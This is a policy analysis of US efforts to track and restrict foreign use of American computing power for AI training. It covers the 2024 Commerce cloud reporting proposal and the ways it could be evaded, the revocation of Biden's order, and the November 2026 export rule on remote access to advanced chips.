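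The evidence that such classification works is encouraging but limited. In one study the researchers cite, software trained on data from more than 3,000 computing jobs was 95 percent accurate in telling different types of AI model apart. The researchers acknowledge that academics ran most of those jobs, on a narrow range of hardware, and that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to the government. If a provider screened 1,000 large jobs, ten of them reportable, that error rate would produce about 50 false alarms alongside nine or ten correct ones. Screening only the largest customers would reduce the number of false alarms, but someone would still have to investigate the rest.

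A customer who wants to hide a training run could also disguise its traces, though this would probably slow the run. Billing records overstate the computing used to train a model because they also include the developer's experiments. Egan and Heim estimate that total use is perhaps two to four times that of the final training run. A provider that saw 2 × 10^26 operations on a bill could not tell from the total whether any single model had crossed the threshold.

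Section 7.308 would have given providers a reason to over-report. It covered transactions that "could result" in training a covered model, so a provider facing penalties might have reported every very large foreign customer. This would not necessarily have been bad for Commerce, since there would have been few such customers, but those who were only running models would have had their business details sent to the government.

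### Splitting a run

Customers can also divide the work among providers so that none sees a total above the threshold. Banks have long had this problem with customers who split cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. An AI developer could do 4 × 10^25 operations with each of three providers, copying the partly trained model from one to the next. The total would be 1.2 × 10^26, but each provider would see less than half the threshold.

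Heim and colleagues suggested that providers measure the rate of computing as well as the total. A customer who rents a very large cluster for ten days looks suspicious even if the total stays low. Egan and Heim wanted providers to share information about large customers, perhaps using cryptographic methods that reveal only the names two companies have in common. They warned that antitrust law might hinder this, since the providers are competitors.

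Splitting a run between sites at the same time is harder, because the chips must exchange data constantly and long-distance links are slower. But a developer who managed it would have avoided the order's interim test if no single site had a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. Commerce could have removed that loophole by dropping the cluster condition. Detecting a run split over time would still have required providers to combine their records, and the draft contained no system for doing so.

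### Attackers who train nothing

A foreign hacker can download a capable model, adapt it and run it on rented servers without having to train a large one. Running a model is not training, so section 7.308 would not have covered it. Because the order was meant to stop people from using American servers for cyberattacks, this gap seems more serious than any of the ways to evade the threshold.

Commerce was less clear about fine-tuning, which means giving a finished model further training on a smaller set of data. It defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, which includes fine-tuning. If the threshold applied to all the computing ever used to train a model, a student abroad who spent a few hundred dollars fine-tuning a very large downloaded model might have triggered a report. If it applied only to the customer's own computing, hardly any fine-tuning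 would have counted. Commerce suggested that it might use the amount of computing in a model's original training, which points toward the broader reading, but it left the question to the later rules.

Egan and Heim focused on the development of new models and left the running of finished ones for later work. They acknowledged that some smaller models already raised concerns about chemical weapons and cyberattacks, but they thought that lowering the threshold enough to catch such models would collect too much information to be useful and burden too many companies. Other safeguards would have to deal with those models. That is a reasonable defense of a scheme meant to give the government early warning of powerful new models, but a weaker defense of a rule that Biden justified as a way to investigate hackers.

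### Training somewhere else

Customers who disliked the reports could rent from foreign companies. Egan and Heim cited an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts, which they considered enough for a large training run. Most belonged to American companies, and only a minority contained AI chips. Egan and Heim therefore expected American rules to have some force, but they feared that the United States would eventually drive customers away if it acted alone, and urged the government to seek matching rules in Europe, Japan and elsewhere.

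Fewer sites can host the training runs covered by the order's interim test. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 101,000 of them need about 70 megawatts before cooling and other equipment. A 10-megawatt data center could power less than a seventh of such a cluster.

American companies' own foreign subsidiaries may have offered an easier way to avoid reporting. They did not count as American providers, so renting a cluster that an Irish subsidiary owned and operated in Ireland might not have triggered a report. But a subsidiary that resold access to its parent's machines would have had to report as a foreign reseller.

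### A fixed number goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to train better models with less computing power, so a threshold that covers the most capable models one year may miss them later. Both groups of researchers anticipated this and wanted the government to revise the threshold regularly.

Egan and Heim suggested an initial threshold at about the amount of computing used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations was instead meant for the next generation of models. According to Heim and colleagues, it largely excluded existing systems but would cover later ones that might pose serious risks.

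A fixed threshold can also cover too many developers. Egan and Heim noted that the computing power used for training was doubling every six to twelve months, which would bring more and more developers above the threshold. They thought a higher one might become appropriate if society got better at handling the risks. Heim and colleagues wanted research into additional signs of danger, such as the kind of training data or the model's design. Those might track risk more closely, but a cloud provider generally can't check them without looking at the customer's code or data. Much of the appeal of counting operations was that it avoided this.

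A lower threshold would help for a while. A run of 10^25 operations would take about 7 million H100-hours and cost about $14 million at the same assumed price, still far more than ordinary cloud customers spend. But faster chips will lower that cost, and each further cut to the threshold would cover more companies with no connection to the most advanced AI. Commerce planned to set the number through interpretive rules, which would have let it revise the number quickly, though providers and their customers might have had no chance to comment first.

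## What became of the proposal, and what governs foreign use of US computing power now?

The 2024 proposal appears to be dormant. Commerce has published no final version, so no American cloud provider has to run a customer identification program or report a foreign customer's training runs. Companies must instead follow an export regulation. Since November 19, 2026, they have needed a license to send advanced AI chips to data centers abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

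### What the revocation of Biden's order removed

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. That ended the interim thresholds and Biden's instructions to Commerce to propose the training reports and the identity checks by foreign resellers. Trump left in place Executive Order 13984, which he had signed four years earlier, and it still directs Commerce to write identity rules for foreign cloud customers. The order depends on the cyber emergency declared in 2015, which lapses each April unless the president renews it, as presidents of both parties have routinely done.

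The draft rule's authority line, where an agency names the laws it relies on, cites Trump's 2021 order (Executive Order 13984) but not Biden's (Executive Order 14110). Commerce could therefore finish the CIP without Biden's order. But Trump's order contains no instruction about AI training, so a court could find that the powers Commerce claimed don't cover the training reports. The safest course for Commerce would be to drop those reports or ask the president for a new order. It is less clear whether the reseller checks have the same problem, because the 2021 order does deal with resellers.

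Commerce also can't use its special measures against particular foreign customers until 180 days after it issues final identity rules. Nearly six years after Trump signed the order, it hasn't issued those rules.

### From cloud rules to chip exports

Export controls are a separate and older body of law, under which the Bureau of Industry and Security decides which goods need a license to go abroad. For a long time the bureau did not treat renting out a computer as exporting it. It advised in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network fell outside its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could usually rent one. (These opinions also weaken ITIF's 2021 argument for using the Entity List against abusive cloud customers.)

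The Biden administration tried to change this in its last week. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and controlled exports of some model weights. It applied to cloud services through conditions on its license exceptions. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, one certification barred companies from passing chips on outside a list of approved countries, including by renting them out as IaaS. For shipments equivalent to more than about 16,000 H100s, the company had to submit its certification to the bureau before the first export.

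Most of the AI diffusion rule never took effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before it was due to apply, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and had told its officials not to enforce it, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). Industry and allied governments had protested against the rule.

In guidance published alongside the announcement, Commerce warned that supplying chips to a cloud provider could require a license if the supplier knew that the provider would use them to train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Commerce also told chip sellers how to vet buyers. Wiley's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* lists the main steps: checking the customer's incorporation date, owners, and headquarters, asking what the chips are for, and getting written assurances from the customer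 and the data center. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* adds red flags, such as a sudden jump in orders or a residential address, and notes that data centers with more than 10 megawatts for such chips deserved extra scrutiny. Ten megawatts can power about 14,000 H100s, not counting cooling. Much of this resembles the CIP, but it was advice, and sellers would apply it to companies buying chips.

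In January 2026, a rule that eased limits on chip exports to China introduced a know-your-customer requirement for renters. The bureau had previously presumed it would refuse applications to sell China chips roughly in the class of Nvidia's H200, but it agreed to consider them case by case. One condition was that the Chinese recipients screen their own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access to the chips, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). This puts a lot of trust in the recipient, which may have the least interest of any party in helping American officials.

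The same rule kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese-headquartered companies located outside China, according to the Federal Register (2026). The bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states that such companies have needed a license for advanced chips since November 2023, whatever country they are in. But when such a company was refused a license, a locally owned data center in the same city could often buy the chips and rent them to it.

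Two bills in Congress were meant to address this gap. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would explicitly extend the 2018 export-control statute to remote access, but the bill appears not to have become law. In June, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar still described rented chips as a loophole when they introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce. Gottheimer argued that China should not be able to evade export controls by "simply renting what they can't buy" (IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026)).

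### The November 2026 rule

Commerce then acted without waiting for a new statute. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, which means it took effect at once and the public comments afterward. According to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed it. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.)

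The central provision is a new section 744.24 of the export regulations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how it works. Anyone who exports covered chips, ships them on from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country needs a license if they know that:

- the chips will go into a data center that provides more than a set amount of computing power, and
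- it provides that computing power to or for companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.

The embargo list has more than 20 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. The data centers can be anywhere abroad, though Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, placed them inside the embargoed countries. The rule mainly matters for data centers outside those countries, since exporters already needed licenses to ship advanced chips to China.

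Suppose a Norwegian data center company orders 2,000 H100s from a server maker and plans to rent 1,000 of them to the Oslo subsidiary of a Chinese internet company. Because the subsidiary's ultimate parent is in China and 1,000 H100s exceed the limit, a server maker that knows of the plan needs a license. If the Norwegian company first rents all the chips to local firms and switches to the Chinese customer a year later, the change of use counts as a new transfer, and the Norwegian company needs the license. If the Chinese company wants the chips only to recommend products in an online shop, the requirement does not apply, because Commerce exempted commercial recommender systems, which it considered a lesser threat.

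Export rules often exempt foreign-made products that contain only a small share of American parts. Morrison Foerster notes that section 744.24 has no such exemption, so the server maker could not avoid the rule by building the chips into a larger foreign-made machine.

#### Knowledge and due diligence

"Knowledge" is the same standard that the 2024 proposal used for training reports. Under the section's text, a server maker that doesn't know who will rent the chips needs no license, but it can't protect itself by declining to ask. The bureau goes further in its summary, stating that data centers and chip exporters must "perform robust due diligence on their customers", including on direct or indirect ownership or control from the embargoed countries or Macau.

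The summary does not define robust due diligence. It specifies no identity documents, retention period or annual certification, which the 2024 proposal either spelled out or left to a written program. The May 2025 guidance is probably the best indication of what Commerce expects. The summary's only reporting duty concerns a different part of the rule, which requires licenses to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because Commerce sees a high risk of diversion there. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent can receive chips in those five countries without that license if the exporter reports the transaction.

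The headquarters test is easier to apply than the 2024 proposal's nationality checks, since large companies rarely hide where they are run from. But a Chinese AI developer could evade it by backing a nominally independent company in Singapore that rents the chips in its own name. The due diligence on ownership and control is presumably meant to catch such cases, but a data center would have to trace investors through several countries to find one. Commerce has also threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

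#### Data centers that already have Chinese customers

Some data centers were already renting more than the permitted amount to such companies when the rule appeared. Under section 744.24(b)(3), these data centers must obtain a license by February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date, or "face future export restrictions". The threat relies on Commerce's control over the supply of chips, since a data center that cannot buy the next generation will soon lose customers. Commerce has not declared that renting out computing power is an export, and Wiley concludes that the bureau has narrowed its old position without abandoning it.

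Morrison Foerster warns that the bureau also made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier data center deals of this kind. Those assertions could matter a lot to companies that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions. It would be awkward for the bureau to try to punish these companies after telling the industry for years that remote access was outside its rules.

### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

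The limit is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that Commerce uses to compare chips. To find a chip's TPP, multiply its peak speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. For the H100:

- At 16-bit precision: 989 × 16 = 15,824
- At 8-bit precision: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The two results are almost the same, so TPP avoids the ambiguity over precision in Biden's interim cluster test. The limit then works out as:

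12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

Newer chips reach it sooner. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them would be enough.

At 16-bit precision, Biden's cluster test required more than 130 times as many H100s as the limit of 758. At 40 percent of full speed, 758 H100s would need over ten years to perform the 10^26 operations in his order, so nobody would train a leading model on a cluster that small. A low limit still makes sense for a rule meant to deny computing power, because several such clusters add up, and a company can use them for experiments, smaller models or running finished ones. Such a limit would have made less sense for a rule meant only to warn the government about the largest training runs.

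TPP measures capacity rather than use, so a customer who rents 700 H100s for three years stays below the limit, while one who rents 800 for a week exceeds it. A limit on capacity is simpler to administer than a limit on the number of operations, because the data center's operator needs to know only how many chips it has made available and to whom.

Commerce adds together the computing power of "linked data centers", sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a customer's chips among them. Two linked sites with 400 H100s each for Chinese customers would have a combined TPP of about 12.7 million and need a license, though neither would need one alone. But a customer could still rent 700 chips from each of three unconnected companies, and the summary of the rule mentions no system for comparing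 their records.

It is less clear whether a data center must add up the chips it rents to different Chinese companies. Wiley describes computing power going to "an entity", which suggests a separate limit for each customer. The bureau's summary refers to "companies", and Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the capacity that serves these customers from the rest, which suggests one limit for all of them. Ten unrelated Chinese firms renting 100 H100s each would exceed a combined limit, but none would exceed a separate one. A combined limit looks more likely, but operators will want Commerce to settle the question.

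### The response so far

Commerce is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster, which advises companies affected by the rule, suggests that they comment on the size of the limit and on how Commerce adds up linked sites. Both are sensible topics, since a small change to either could determine whether a data center needs a license. But commenters have less leverage than in 2021 or 2024, because the rule already applies to them while Commerce reviews their comments.

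In Congress, the pressure is for stricter controls. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* describes growing hostility to Nvidia in both parties. Supporters of the rule can point out that it extends existing restrictions on purchased chips to rented ones. The main objections are that foreign data centers must bear the cost of investigating their customers for an American agency, and that some may buy fewer American chips as a result. Industry made a similar complaint about the 2024 proposal, but it is weaker here because advanced AI chips are much harder to replace than ordinary rented servers.

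### Comparing the two approaches

Both schemes make companies find out who is using American computing power, but they have little else in common.

| | 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None | Binding since November 19, 2026 |
| Customers of concern | All foreign customers | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau |
| Who does the checking | American cloud providers and their foreign resellers | Chip exporters and data centers abroad |
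| Purpose | Deter and trace attackers; learn of large training runs | Deny advanced computing power to rivals |
| Scale | Any account, even a free trial; training reports only for large models | More than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s |
| Main consequence | Identity records, reports to Commerce | A license requirement |

The November rule is stricter where it applies, because it lets Commerce refuse a license for a Chinese company's training run, while the 2024 proposal would mainly have informed Commerce of the run. The rule also covers data centers that the proposal left out, including those of American companies' foreign subsidiaries. These subsidiaries now need to know whether their large customers have Chinese parent companies.

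However, the rule has its own geographical gap because it applies only to chips that companies export or move around abroad. A data center in Virginia can buy its chips without exporting anything, so a Chinese company that rents them over the internet does not appear to trigger section 744.24. The 2024 proposal would have required providers to report training runs by that kind of customer. The Cloud Security Act would address part of this gap, but only by allowing providers to report voluntarily.

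### The attacker with a few ordinary servers

None of this does much about the problem Commerce raised in 2021. Suppose a hacker abroad signs up with an American provider under a false name, pays with a stolen card, rents three ordinary servers in Ohio and uses them to break into a hospital. The servers contain no advanced AI chips, so using them does not count toward the TPP limit, and no one exports them, because they stay in the United States. The hacker may not belong to a company, and could come from a country that is not on the embargo list.

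The result would be much the same if the hacker wanted to use AI. A server with eight H100s can run a capable downloaded model, but the server's TPP is about 127,000, roughly 1 percent of the limit. Even if the server were in a data center abroad, the rule would give nobody a reason to ask who was renting it.

Other laws still apply to such customers. American providers may not do business with people under US sanctions, and investigators can demand any records a provider holds. But no federal rule under the 2021 order requires a provider to establish the customer's name before renting out servers, or to keep the log-in history afterward. Each provider decides for itself whether to do so, as it did when Commerce issued the 2021 notice.
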